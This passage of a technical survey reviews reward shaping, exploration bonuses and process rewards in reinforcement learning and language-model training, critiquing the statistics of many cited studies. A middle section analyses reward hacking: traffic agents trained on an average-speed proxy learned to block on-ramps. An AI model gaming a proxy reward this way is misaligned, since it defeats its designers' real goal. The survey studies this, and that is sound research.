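The study compared each objective with the task reward and with human similarity, the overlap between the screens an agent saw and those human players saw. Within individual environments, 23 of the 24 correlations were positive. The remaining one, between empowerment and task reward in Montezuma's Revenge, was zero. Across all the environments, the objectives correlated more strongly with human similarity than with task reward.

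| Objective | Correlation with human similarity | Correlation with task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Input entropy | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |

The 23 positive results are weaker evidence than they seem. Each correlation within an environment is based on five to seven agents and is not statistically significant. The agent that did nothing also has a large influence, because it scored at or near the bottom on every measure. Excluding it lowers the correlation between input entropy and task reward, calculated from the values Matusch and colleagues list, from 0.28 to −0.13 in Seaquest and from 0.19 to −0.12 in Montezuma's Revenge, but leaves it at about 0.85 in Breakout. The correlation of 0.98 in Minecraft comes almost entirely from the difference between this inactive agent and four others with nearly identical task rewards.

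The results also depend on how one defines an objective. Information gain had a correlation of 0.49 with task reward when the researchers counted each distinct transition once, and −0.44 when they counted every repetition. They chose to count each transition once because the games are nearly deterministic, so a repeated transition provides little new information. Still, a designer who can choose among such definitions can often find one that correlates with task reward.

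These correlations do not show that training on these objectives would help. They compare trained agents that differ in several ways, and a capable agent may see many screens because it survives longer. A weak correlation does not rule out a benefit either. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent trained on the task reward alone earned 0.0003 per step, while an agent that also received the random network distillation bonus earned 4.24, but the agent with the highest input entropy received only the bonus and earned 0.22. The bonus probably helped, although the two agents trained on the task reward came from different code libraries, so comparing them does not isolate its effect.

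In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) applied similar measures to adults, children and artificial agents playing Crafter, a simplified game in the style of Minecraft. They trained 13 agents on each of three rewards. Entropy and empowerment rose during play in every group, including agents rewarded only for the game's own achievements. On both measures, those agents matched agents trained on a novelty bonus. Agents trained on an entropy-based bonus ended with lower entropy than either of these groups. Some of the rise occurs because both measures accumulate over all the episodes so far, so they can grow with experience even if the policy does not improve.

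### Testing step scores by replaying episodes

Correlation over a whole run says little about whether a process reward favours the right steps. Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, tested this more directly in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The method rewinds an episode to a chosen turn, takes either the original action or an alternative, and lets the same language model continue to the end. The effect of the original action is then

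success rate after the original action − average success rate after four alternatives.

Zhang measured this effect twice, with independent random seeds, for four turns in each of 43 episodes. Each measurement used 16 continuations for each of five actions per turn, making 27,520 continuations in total.

The two measurements had a Pearson correlation of 0.736 but a Spearman correlation of only 0.330. The Pearson coefficient measures how closely the values follow a straight line, so a few turns with large effects can dominate it, while the Spearman coefficient uses only their rank order. The gap suggests that the measurements agreed on a few large effects and much less on how to order the rest. Zhang could distinguish only 3 of the 172 effects from zero. Both coefficients were 0.236 when the first measurement used a single continuation per action, and the Spearman coefficient rose much less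 than the Pearson as the number of continuations grew to 16. Agreement was better within episodes, with a median Spearman correlation of 0.600, but ties left the correlation undefined in 14 of the 43 episodes.

When researchers validate a process reward against replay, its scores cannot reliably match a ranking that changes when the replay is repeated. Zhang compared replay results with the grades of a judge, a 72-billion-parameter language model that rated each turn −1, 0 or 1. The median correlation within an episode was 0.114, which is weak but unlikely to be chance. The results did not establish that the judge's scores matched replay better than a shuffled copy of them did. The comparison used an older set of replays with three continuations per action, and the noise from so few continuations tends to pull correlations towards zero. With 16 continuations the median was 0.775, but Zhang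 could calculate the correlation for only 13 episodes, and the uncertainty interval reached down to zero.

A more practical test is whether the scores can be used to find a turn in a failed episode where a different action could still have led to success. For each of 30 failures, a score was used to select one of four turns. A first set of replays identified the best alternative action at that turn, and a second set measured how often it succeeded. One score was the model's confidence in its action. Another, called implicit credit, used the probability the model gave to its action after seeing how the episode ended. With either score, switching to the alternative raised success by 8.54 percentage points over repeating the original action.

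That gain could come from choosing a good turn or from choosing a good action at that turn. Zhang therefore applied the same rule for choosing actions to randomly selected turns. Turns chosen by confidence or implicit credit did 3.33 points better than the random ones (interval −2.1 to 13.3), and turns chosen by the judge did 3.54 points better (interval 0 to 9.0). The scores may have a useful advantage over random selection, but 30 failures are too few to establish one. A short training test was also inconclusive, partly because only 7 of the 96 groups of episodes trained with hindsight information had any difference in reward.

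### Correlations that break under training

A correlation between a shaping reward and performance describes the agent's behavior so far, which training on that reward then changes. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, studied this with proxy rewards, which stand in for an objective that designers cannot specify exactly. They define a proxy by its correlation with the task reward over the states and actions of a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. If an agent trained on the proxy gets less task reward than the base policy, they call this reward hacking.

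One of their environments is a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars can ease congestion for everyone. The task reward rises as total commuting time falls, and the proxy reward is average speed. The two rewards are correlated when people drive normally. Agents trained on average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so cars on the motorway moved freely while those on the ramps never got through.

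In all five environments, each proxy correlated with the task reward under the base policy, but the correlation broke down when an agent trained on the proxy alone. The table gives the median task reward over five seeds. The last column shows agents trained with an added penalty for departing from the base policy's states and actions, at the best penalty strength tested.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty |
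|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot training | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

A short calculation explains why. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy, and let r be their correlation. The proxy then splits into two parts:

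proxy = r × task reward + √(1 − r²) × remainder,

where the remainder has no correlation with the task reward under the base policy. Training on the proxy can increase either part. How far the remainder can rise depends on how much the agent's behaviour has changed, which Laidlaw and colleagues measure with the chi-squared divergence D. This number grows quickly when the agent spends time in situations the base policy rarely reached. The result is a guarantee:

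gain in task reward ≥ [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²)D)] / r.

Suppose that r is 0.8 and the proxy has risen by one standard deviation. If D is 1, the task reward has risen by at least 0.5. If D is 9, the guarantee allows the task reward to have fallen by one standard deviation. The task reward can therefore rise or fall with the same correlation and the same rise in the proxy. The last column of the table supports this account, because agents that stayed closer to familiar behaviour improved on the base policy in every environment.

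These agents received only the proxy, whereas a shaping reward is added to the task reward, which still penalizes some of the drift. This protection fails when the shaping reward is large enough. In the corridor example, steps to the right correlate with reaching the exit until the agent learns that it can earn more by looping.

A signal may also track the task reward for an irrelevant reason. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), Michaud, Gleave and Russell trained networks to predict the reward in Atari games from the screen. In Seaquest, the network relied mainly on the displayed score, which changes at the moment a point is earned, and its predictions became very noisy without the score on screen. The Breakout network followed the ball, because the score there updates one step too late to help. A reward model that has learned the wrong rule can still train a good policy.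 In a simple grid world, a network had learned to check whether the goal marker had disappeared instead of whether the agent had reached it. Its outputs were badly wrong in a version with two goals, yet agents trained on them there did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward.

### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

Researchers usually judge reward models for language models by accuracy, the share of answer pairs that a model ranks in the right order. Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Suppose one model scores three answers 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Both rank the answers identically, but if the baseline is the average score, the second model produces advantages 40 times smaller. The policy then learns much more slowly, unless the training method rescales the scores as GRPO does.

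Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved a theorem about reward variance, the spread of a reward model's scores over the answers that the current policy is likely to write. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3, so an eightfold drop in variance doubles the minimum time. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow if the model gives nearly the same score to every answer the policy is likely to write.

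They tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong reward model as the task reward. They trained five other reward models on different mixtures of data and built a sixth by squeezing the task reward's scores together without changing their order. The sixth was perfectly accurate but had a variance of only 0.111. The policy improved much more slowly with it than with a model that had 66% accuracy on the policy's own answers and a variance of 0.630. After one pass through the data, variance had a correlation of 0.834 with the gain in task reward, compared with −0.283 for accuracy on the policy's own answers. For the first couple of passes, training on one of the imperfect models worked better than training on the task reward itself.

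The negative correlation comes from a handful of reward models, one of them built to be accurate and slow, so it does not mean that accuracy is harmful. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.940. Accuracy also matters more as training continues, because gains from an inaccurate model level off sooner and may reverse. In a second experiment with publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest increase in its own score but was too inaccurate to produce the best task reward. Which reward model worked best also depended on the language model being trained, so no single ranking of reward models can hold for every language model.

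In a larger comparison, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*) trained each of four language models with each of 13 reward models, running each combination three times. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in task reward was always below 0.4 and sometimes negative. The same was true of adjusted accuracy measures that ignore errors unlikely to affect training, though these usually predicted the gain better than plain accuracy did.

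This is partly because policy gradients favour answers that are already common. If a mediocre answer is much more likely than an excellent one, rewarding it moderately can draw the policy towards it and stall learning there. Shang and colleagues tested this with instructions that contained two constraints. One group of models earned 0.5 for each constraint they met, and another earned 1 only for meeting both. Partial credit correlates with full success, but when one constraint was much easier at the start, it could lead the model to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward taught both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well. In some cases with constraints of unequal difficulty, however, only partial credit succeeded.

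### What correlation is good for

Correlation is most useful when the signal isn't used for training. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes several answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. The policy does not change, so it cannot drift from the behaviour on which the correlation held. Scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark of reward-model accuracy, strongly predicted best-of-N performance across a large set of reward models. For reinforcement learning, performance also depended on whether the reward model and the policy came from the same family of models. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-N selection, but not always for training.

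A designer can also use correlation to narrow down candidate signals before spending compute on training. Stored episodes can be used to check whether a proposed progress signal is higher in successful attempts than in failed ones, and whether it distinguishes between the attempts the current policy produces. A signal that fails both checks is a poor candidate. These checks are less suitable for exploration bonuses, which may help by leading the agent to situations the stored episodes do not contain.

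*Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) uses this correlation throughout training to adjust a shaping reward. The agent receives a curiosity bonus for transitions it cannot predict, and a small network sets the bonus's weight in each state. The network learns to make the weighted bonus correlate with the task reward that follows. In small grid worlds with rare rewards, the paper reports faster and steadier learning than with a fixed weight. The method can do little until the agent has found some task reward, because a return that is always zero cannot correlate with the bonus. Changing the weights also changes how much bonus the agent receives overall, so the improvement may come from that change rather than from weighting the right states.

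If a shaping reward and the task reward have been rising together during training, the point where they diverge is often more informative than the period before it. When the shaping reward keeps rising while the task reward falls, there is reason to stop and look at what the agent is doing. This divergence is only visible if the task reward is logged separately. In the traffic simulator, a plot of average speed would have shown steady progress while cars stood still on the ramps.

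## Training with and without the shaping reward in games, planning and robotics

To find out how well an agent would have done without a shaping reward, designers train a second set of agents with the reward removed. They can use a training log to spot a shaping reward that has gone wrong, but not to make this comparison.

### What the two arms must share

An ablation compares agents trained with the shaping reward to agents trained without it. Both groups should have the same learning algorithm, network, number of seeds, amount of experience and tuning effort. The designer scores both on task reward alone, because a score that included the shaping reward would favour the agents trained on it.

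A difference between the learners can easily outweigh the effect of the reward. In *Optimistic Policy Regularization*, Pham, Vaze and Chin (2026) added a bonus for actions that were common in an agent's own best episodes. Over 49 Atari games, their agent reached a median score of 148.4%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player 100%. The published median for proximal policy optimization (PPO), the policy-gradient method they built on, was 82.0%.

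The two agents also differed in other ways, including the network that processes the screen. On a set of ten games, Pham and colleagues found that changing only the network, with no bonus in either arm, raised the median from 56.4% to 152.6%. When both arms had the better network, the bonus added only 4 points on average over three seeds. The differences for the three seeds were +4.0, −43.2 and +51.1 points, so it is uncertain whether the bonus helps or hurts.

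Tuning can make a useless bonus look helpful, because the designer must choose its weight. Suppose a bonus has no effect, scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the designer tries five weights with five seeds each. The best of the five averages will exceed the true average by about 8 points by chance. Training again with the chosen weight and fresh seeds removes this advantage. The agent trained without the bonus also needs a comparable search over its own settings, such as the learning rate.

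### How many seeds a gain needs

With a standard deviation of 15 points between seeds and five seeds per arm, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

√(15²/5 + 15²/5) ≈ 9.5 points.

An observed gain of 10 points is then barely one standard error from zero. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −12 to +32, so the result is compatible with moderate harm as well as a large benefit. If the true gain were 10 points, an experiment of this size would reach statistical significance only about 16% of the time. Significance would require an observed difference of about 22 points or more, so every significant positive result would be at least twice the true gain. With 41 seeds per arm, the standard error falls to 3.3 points, and a gain of 10 points is three standard errors from zero.

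Designers can also start from the gain they want to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of seeds per arm is roughly

n ≈ 15.7 × (standard deviation between seeds / Δ)².

In the example, this gives 36 seeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, applies the same calculation to runs with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. Detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds per arm, 3 points takes 44, and 2 points takes about 99. The standard deviation must come from separate training runs, because testing one trained agent on a thousand more episodes makes that agent's score more precise but doesn't help predict how the next training run would turn out.

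Small samples have misled researchers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten training runs of one algorithm on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The runs differed only in their random seeds. When the researchers split them into two groups of five, a test over the whole course of training found a difference between the groups with p = 0.0016. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) compared two algorithms in the same simulator with five seeds each and obtained p = 0.031, although the algorithms' true performance was the same.

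A 5% significance threshold produces a false positive in, on average, one of every twenty comparisons where no difference exists. A researcher who tests a bonus on many games therefore needs a stricter threshold for each game. Colas and colleagues recommend considering the simplest correction, which is to divide 5% by the number of comparisons.

### Exploration bonuses in Atari games

Exploration bonuses have been tested this way several times. *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) introduced a bonus for events that a learned model of the game predicted poorly. Across 14 Atari games, agents with the bonus learned faster than agents that explored by occasionally making random moves, but the bonus lowered the score in one of the games, Q*bert.

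A year later, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, obtained much more striking results with a bonus based on counting. An agent that could count its visits to each situation could reward itself for going where the count was low. In a video game, however, almost every screen is slightly different, so nearly all the counts would be zero. Bellemare and colleagues trained a model that estimates the probability of each screen and used it to calculate a substitute for the count. If the model gives a screen probability ρ beforehand and ρ′ after seeing it once more, the pseudo-count is

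N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

Seeing a familiar screen once more hardly changes its probability, so its pseudo-count is high. The bonus was 0.05/√(N + 0.01), where N is the pseudo-count. This gives 0.5 for a completely new screen, 0.05 at a pseudo-count of 1, and 0.005 at 100.

"Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation" (Bellemare et al., 2016) compared agents trained with and without a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states on five hard Atari games, with five runs per setting. Both groups used the same modified learning algorithm, which mattered because the modification improved results even without the bonus. The largest gains came in Venture and Montezuma's Revenge. Most earlier agents had scored close to zero in Montezuma's Revenge, whose first level has 24 rooms. The agent with the bonus learned to reach 15 of them within 50 million frames, and one run was consistently scoring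 6,600 points by 100 million frames.

Bellemare and colleagues also added the bonus to a different learner, A3C, and trained it on 60 games. A3C failed to score at least 50% better than random play in 15 games without the bonus and in 10 with it. The gain appeared with two learners, so it is unlikely to have come from a quirk of one of them.

Over the next three years, researchers proposed several more bonuses and often reported record scores on Montezuma's Revenge. Their agents also differed in learning algorithm and length of training, which made it hard to tell how much the bonuses had contributed. Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) removed these differences in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*. They trained every agent for 200 million frames using Rainbow, a neural-network version of Q-learning that combines several improvements, and ran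 five seeds per method. The bonuses included the pseudo-count of 2016, random network distillation, and a curiosity bonus for outcomes the agent could not predict. The control agent used only ε-greedy exploration, taking a random action a small fraction of the time.

On Montezuma's Revenge, the control agent did poorly, while the other exploration methods consistently reached 2,500 points. The pseudo-count bonus reached about 5,000, similar to the newer bonuses. The experiment confirmed that a bonus helps in this game, but found no significant progress in bonuses since 2016.

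The benefit largely disappeared elsewhere. In the other hard games, Taïga and colleagues saw no general difference between agents with bonuses and the control agent, although the control agent scored higher by a significant margin in Gravitar. In games where exploration is easy, the pseudo-count bonus lowered the score in every game except Seaquest, and the two newer bonuses only matched the control agent.

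Taïga and colleagues suggest that much of the apparent progress on hard games came from better learning algorithms. Researchers had classified these games as hard because an early algorithm failed at them with ε-greedy exploration, but Rainbow did much better with the same exploration. Their comparison is limited because they tuned the bonuses only on Montezuma's Revenge and left out techniques that had been critical to random network distillation's published scores. They also ran only five seeds per method, which is too few to rule out modest gains.

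### What researchers have found since

Later experiments broadly support the finding that the effect depends on the game. *RLeXplore* (2024) compares bonuses in five games with difficult exploration and reports substantial gains in most of them, but a decline in Gravitar. One of the five is Seaquest, which Taïga and colleagues had classified as easy. The agent without a bonus was among the worst in that game, so how hard a game is to explore seems to depend partly on the learner.

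Researchers have also continued to improve the bonuses. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), an agent with a bonus for learning progress reached non-trivial scores in Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, while random network distillation took 50 million. But none of the agents in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did well in Private Eye.

Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, investigated why the same bonus helps in some cases and hurts in others. In one of their tasks, an agent must find an invisible path across a grid. Each wrong step sends it back to the start, but the path stays the same throughout the episode, so the agent can succeed by remembering what it has tried. The researchers paired networks that have different kinds of memory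 with a bonus for observations new within the episode. They also compared a reward for success alone with a version that gave 0.1 for each step of progress along the path. The table gives the average success rate over ten seeds.

| Type of memory | Success reward, no bonus | Success reward, bonus | Progress reward, no bonus | Progress reward, bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
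| GRU | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

With the success reward, the bonus more than tripled the success rate of RetNet and GatedDeltaNet but barely helped GRU, an older design. It made the agent without memory worse. The bonus sends an agent to new squares, but an agent that cannot remember its visits gains nothing from them. The standard deviation between RetNet runs was 0.05 or less, so RetNet's gain of 0.40 is more than twenty standard errors from zero.

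When added to the progress reward, the same bonus lowered RetNet's success rate from 0.75 to 0.61 and GRU's from 0.31 to 0.18. The agents already learned which squares to remember from the progress reward, and the bonus interfered with it. A second bonus, given only on the first visit to a place in each episode, interfered much less.

The bonus helped most when exploring was penalized. Malegaonkar and colleagues deducted 1/128 of a point for each step off the path, a penalty that a perfect agent would never incur. Without a bonus, every network's success rate fell to zero because the agents settled on policies that avoided exploration. RetNet's success rate with the bonus was 0.55. Neither bonus made a substantial difference in another task, where the agent had to repeat a sequence of symbols shown on a fixed schedule and so had nothing to seek out.

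RetNet succeeded 75% of the time with the progress reward and 16% without it, so the reward clearly mattered, but removing it took away both a frequent signal and information about the path. Malegaonkar and colleagues also rewarded agents about as often for returning to squares they already knew. RetNet then succeeded only 7% of the time, which suggests that frequent rewards alone do not explain the gain. However, these rewards were 128 times smaller than the progress reward, and a proper placebo would match its size as well as its frequency. In the other studies described here, as with process rewards in language models, removing a signal cannot by itself show whether its information mattered.

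### Faster learning in control tasks

Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller (2025), in *NFQ2.0*, trained an agent on a physical machine with and without a shaping reward. The agent had to swing up a pole hanging from a cart on a rail and keep it balanced. In the shaped version, the penalty for each step shrank as the pole rose, provided the cart was near the centre of the rail. In the unshaped version, the penalty was constant, except that it fell to zero when the pole was in a wide target region, within about 66 degrees of upright, and the cart was near the centre. The researchers compared the resulting policies by the number of steps until the pole stayed within 10 degrees of upright and by its average deviation afterwards, neither of which depends on the reward used.

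They also tried a different remedy, adding a recording of one successful episode to the training data of agents with the unshaped reward.

| | Shaped | Unshaped | Unshaped with one demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| Episodes to best policy | 93 | 162 | 72 and 107 |
| Steps to a stable upright pole | 66 | 68 | 67 and 60 |
| Average deviation (degrees) | 1.56 | 2.20 | 1.58 and 1.48 |

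The averages for the unshaped reward leave out the failed run, in which the agent never reached the target region in 300 episodes. In the other four runs, the agent first reached it around episodes 45, 70, 145 and 210, and then improved quickly. The average saving of 68 episodes is only about 1.9 standard errors because the unshaped runs varied widely. Even so, the curves suggest that the shaping reward helped mainly by leading the agent to the target region early. A single demonstration of reaching that region produced similar learning speed without shaping, which supports this explanation, though it was tested in only two runs.

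Shaping made almost no difference to how fast the final policies raised the pole. The shaped runs balanced it more steadily, plausibly because the shaped penalty kept falling as the pole approached the exact vertical. The unshaped penalty was zero anywhere in the target region, so it gave the agent no reason to be more precise.

Hau and Abate (2026) found an even larger effect on speed in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*. Their agent had to "reach the first goal, then the second, then the third" on a slippery 10 × 10 grid. This instruction was written in temporal logic, a formal language for instructions that unfold over time. A finite automaton tracked which stage the agent had reached, and a potential function based on the automaton rewarded the agent for advancing to new stages.

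With shaping, the agent's learning converged in 75 episodes, and it then completed the task 99.8% of the time. Without shaping, it succeeded only 5.67% of the time after 75 episodes, but reached a similar level after 175. The measured benefit therefore falls from about 94 percentage points at episode 75 to close to zero at episode 175, as theory predicts for potential-based shaping. This dependence on timing is a reason to report whole learning curves, or to fix the training budget before seeing the results.

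### Small differences in planning

In planning problems, an agent must find a sequence of actions that achieves a set of goals, such as stacking blocks in a given order or delivering packages. *Understanding Reward Shaping in Planning* (Shuhailo, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2026) compared eight reward designs and one method based on preferences between solutions. It used nine domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and measured the share of problems solved. All the reward designs used PPO with the same network and settings, and each had three runs.

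The simplest design gave one reward at the end of each attempt, equal to the number of goals met at that point. Agents trained this way solved 40.4% of the problems on average. Adding a potential based on the estimated distance to the goals raised this to 41.6%. The potential helped most in the block-stacking domain, where the share solved rose from 62.9% to 70.2%, but it lowered the average in four of the nine domains. In the planetary rover domain, agents trained with the potential solved more problems but often found much longer solutions. An overall gain of 1.2 points from three runs per design is weak evidence, especially since it is the best result among several designs.

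Another common design rewards each change in the number of goals achieved. With it, the agent solved 39.5% of the problems, about the same as with the single final reward. This is expected without discounting, because the changes add up to the final number of goals minus the initial number, so the agent receives the same total, only earlier.

Other designs made performance much worse. Rewarding the agent only when it beat its previous best number of goals reduced the overall share to 32.6%, and the share in the transport domain from 71.4% to 30.7%. Rewarding relative improvement, which made earlier goals count for more than later ones, reduced the overall share to 28.1%. These designs replaced the final reward instead of adding to it, so the results show the risk of a badly chosen training reward more than the effect of shaping. The baseline reward was also fairly informative, since an agent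 that achieved three of five goals received a reward of 3. Shaping therefore had less to contribute than it would in a task that rewards only complete success.

### Fading the shaping reward

If shaping mainly helps early in training, a designer can gradually reduce its weight λ to zero, as the PIES method does with exploration bonuses. A permanent bonus may bias the agent away from the best policy, according to *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

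The initial weight of a fading bonus still matters. *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, includes an experiment with such bonuses in a grid of four rooms. With a weight of 5, the agent practically ignored the task reward until the bonus had faded enough. When the weight was too small, the agent stayed in familiar areas and was unlikely to find anything better.

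In *AtomicRL*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested fading on a simulated robot arm that follows multi-stage written instructions. They used two optimizers, PPO and their own method, SAPO, to compare a reward for completing the whole task, a reward for each completed subtask, and a dense reward for continuous progress within subtasks. When a robot completes the first subtasks and then fails, PPO also lowers the advantages of the earlier, successful actions. SAPO weakens this effect at the boundaries between subtasks.

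| Reward | Success with PPO | Success with SAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Whole task only | 78.2% | 87.8% |
| Each subtask | 80.2% | 89.4% |
| Dense progress | 81.8% | 89.0% |
| Dense progress, faded | – | 89.6% |

Dense rewards did best under PPO, but the sparser subtask rewards did slightly better under SAPO. Zhang and colleagues argue that dense rewards guide a weak policy but later dilute the signal for finishing the task. Fading out the dense rewards gave the best of the four results under SAPO.

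The scores are too close to establish that subtask rewards outperform dense ones under SAPO, or that fading helps. Each score comes from about 500 trials, and the differences amount to two trials for subtask rewards and three for fading. Chance variation between trials gives each difference a standard error of about 2 percentage points, not counting variation between training runs. Changing the optimizer while keeping the same whole-task reward raised the score by 9.6 points, much more than this sampling error.

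Pham and colleagues also found little difference on their ten Atari games, where the median was 156.6% with a fading bonus and 154.9% with a constant one. Fading made a large difference only in a small simulated task where they deliberately reversed the bonus so that it rewarded the wrong actions. Agents without the bonus reached 0.995, while those with a strong constant bonus ended at −0.805. When the bonus instead faded to zero over 40 updates, agents recovered to 0.990.

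## Step-level rewards compared with final-answer rewards in language models

Process rewards are the language-model counterpart of the subtask rewards used for robots. Recent studies have trained models with and without them, and their results differ on how much the step scores help. The studies also vary in where the scores come from and how the update uses them.

### How step scores enter the update

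The simplest way to score a step is to compare it with a known solution. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) did this with GSM8K, a set of about 8,800 grade-school word problems with worked solutions. A step scored 1 if it matched a calculation in the worked solution and 0 otherwise. The process reward was the share of steps that matched, with a penalty for answers much longer than the worked solution.

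When worked solutions aren't available, designers can train a second model to score the steps. Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, built such a scorer for agents that analyze data files by writing and running code. The scorer can run code to check a step. It gives 1 for a correct step, 0 for an error that ruins the attempt, and 0.5 for a mistake the agent can still correct, such as guessing the wrong column name.

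Both studies combine the two rewards in a weighted average:

reward = w × average step score + (1 − w) × outcome reward.

Suppose GRPO compares four wrong answers in which 75%, 50%, 25% and 25% of the steps are right. The outcome reward alone would produce no update. If the step-level reward has any weight w above zero, the answers' advantages are +1.51, +0.30, −0.90 and −0.90, so the answer with the most correct steps becomes more probable.

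A process reward could also assign credit to particular steps. If a solution goes wrong at its sixth step, the ideal update would reinforce the first five and discourage only the sixth. Averaging the step scores loses this benefit, because every token in the answer then receives the same advantage. The main process-reward methods compared here all reduce the steps to one score per answer, so any benefit they show comes from ranking whole answers, not from locating mistakes within them.

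### Gains in school mathematics and data analysis

Palandye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, using GRPO with five answers per prompt. They tested it on 1,319 new problems.

| Training | Weight of process reward (w) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.13% |
| Outcome only | 0 | 53.75% |
| Mixed | 0.1 | 49.30% |
| Mixed | 0.5 | 57.40% |
| Mixed | 0.9 | 61.10% |
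| Process only | 1 | 63.73% |

The untrained model had to answer without writing out its reasoning, so its score is not a fair baseline for the effect of training. It is fairer to compare process-only with outcome-only training, whose scores differ by 10 points. The standard error of this difference is about 2 points because of the limited number of test problems. But each score comes from a single training run. If runs with different seeds had a standard deviation of 5 points, as in the example from *What Broke & Why*, the standard error would be about 7 points and the result much less certain.

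The process reward also gave the model information from the worked solutions that the outcome-only run lacked. To find out whether rewarding steps is a good use of that information, researchers would need to compare it with another use of the same solutions, such as training the model to imitate them.

It is also unclear whether accuracy rose because the reasoning improved. Palandye and colleagues examined the reasoning on only 45 questions, so their figures are rough. The process-only model's reasoning was logically valid in 22% of its answers, and 64% of its steps matched the worked solutions. For the outcome-only model, the figures were 40% and 77%. The paper's abstract describes the process-only model's reasoning as more valid and closer to the reference length, but its table shows the opposite for both. The mixture with a weight of 0.9 did best, with 60% valid reasoning and 84% matching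 steps.

Qiu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model with equal weights for step-level and outcome rewards and four attempts per prompt. When the last step's score disagreed with the outcome reward, they replaced it with the outcome reward, so every successful attempt earned more than every failed one. The model scored 78.73% on DABench and 64.84% on TableBench, two tests of data analysis. Both scores were higher than those of the model trained on outcome rewards alone.

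The outcome-only model's outputs also became less varied. Its entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, fell to about 0.12 after 200 training steps, and its reward stopped rising. With step scores, entropy stayed around 0.18 and the reward kept rising. That reward included the step scores, so it could rise without more answers being correct. The chance of solving a problem within three attempts is stronger evidence, and it increased with step scores but not with outcome rewards alone.

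Qiu and colleagues conclude that finer-grained rewards encourage more thorough exploration. This is plausible because their scorer gives partial credit for mistakes that help the agent learn about a file. However, the extra updates from groups where all attempts fail might have kept training from stalling, regardless of what the scores measured. The outcome-only run was also a weak baseline once it had stalled, and a version tuned to preserve entropy might have narrowed the gap.

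### How much weight the steps need

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the process weight from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2 in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*. They trained a model with 107 million parameters from scratch on stories in which people sell, lend, break and repair objects. A program generates the stories, so the correct chain of reasoning is known exactly. In an abductive task, the story leaves out an event or an initial fact, and the model has to work backwards to find it.

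In this study, a correct answer earned 1 − w, plus w if its reasoning matched the correct chain in full, where w is the weight on reasoning. A wrong answer earned nothing, however good its reasoning. With a weight of 0, reinforcement learning pushed the model's performance on abductive tasks below its level before this training. A weight of 0.2 repaired the loss. The pattern appeared with both training-data mixes that Zhu and colleagues tested. Deductive tasks, which ask the model to follow events forwards, improved most at a weight of 0.8.

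This process reward separates correct answers with sound reasoning from lucky guesses, but it gives all failed answers the same score. Suppose all six answers in a group are correct, but only three have sound reasoning. Those three earn 1, while the other three earn 0.8 if the process reward has a weight of 0.2, or 0.2 if it has a weight of 0.8. In either case GRPO rescales the rewards to advantages of +1 and −1, so the two weights have the same effect in such a group.

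The test favoured the process reward because it counted an answer as correct only if the reasoning matched too. The outcome-only model was not rewarded for matching the reasoning, so its lower score on abductive tasks may be due to worse reasoning traces rather than fewer correct answers. Zhu and colleagues ran each setting only once, so small differences between weights are weak evidence.

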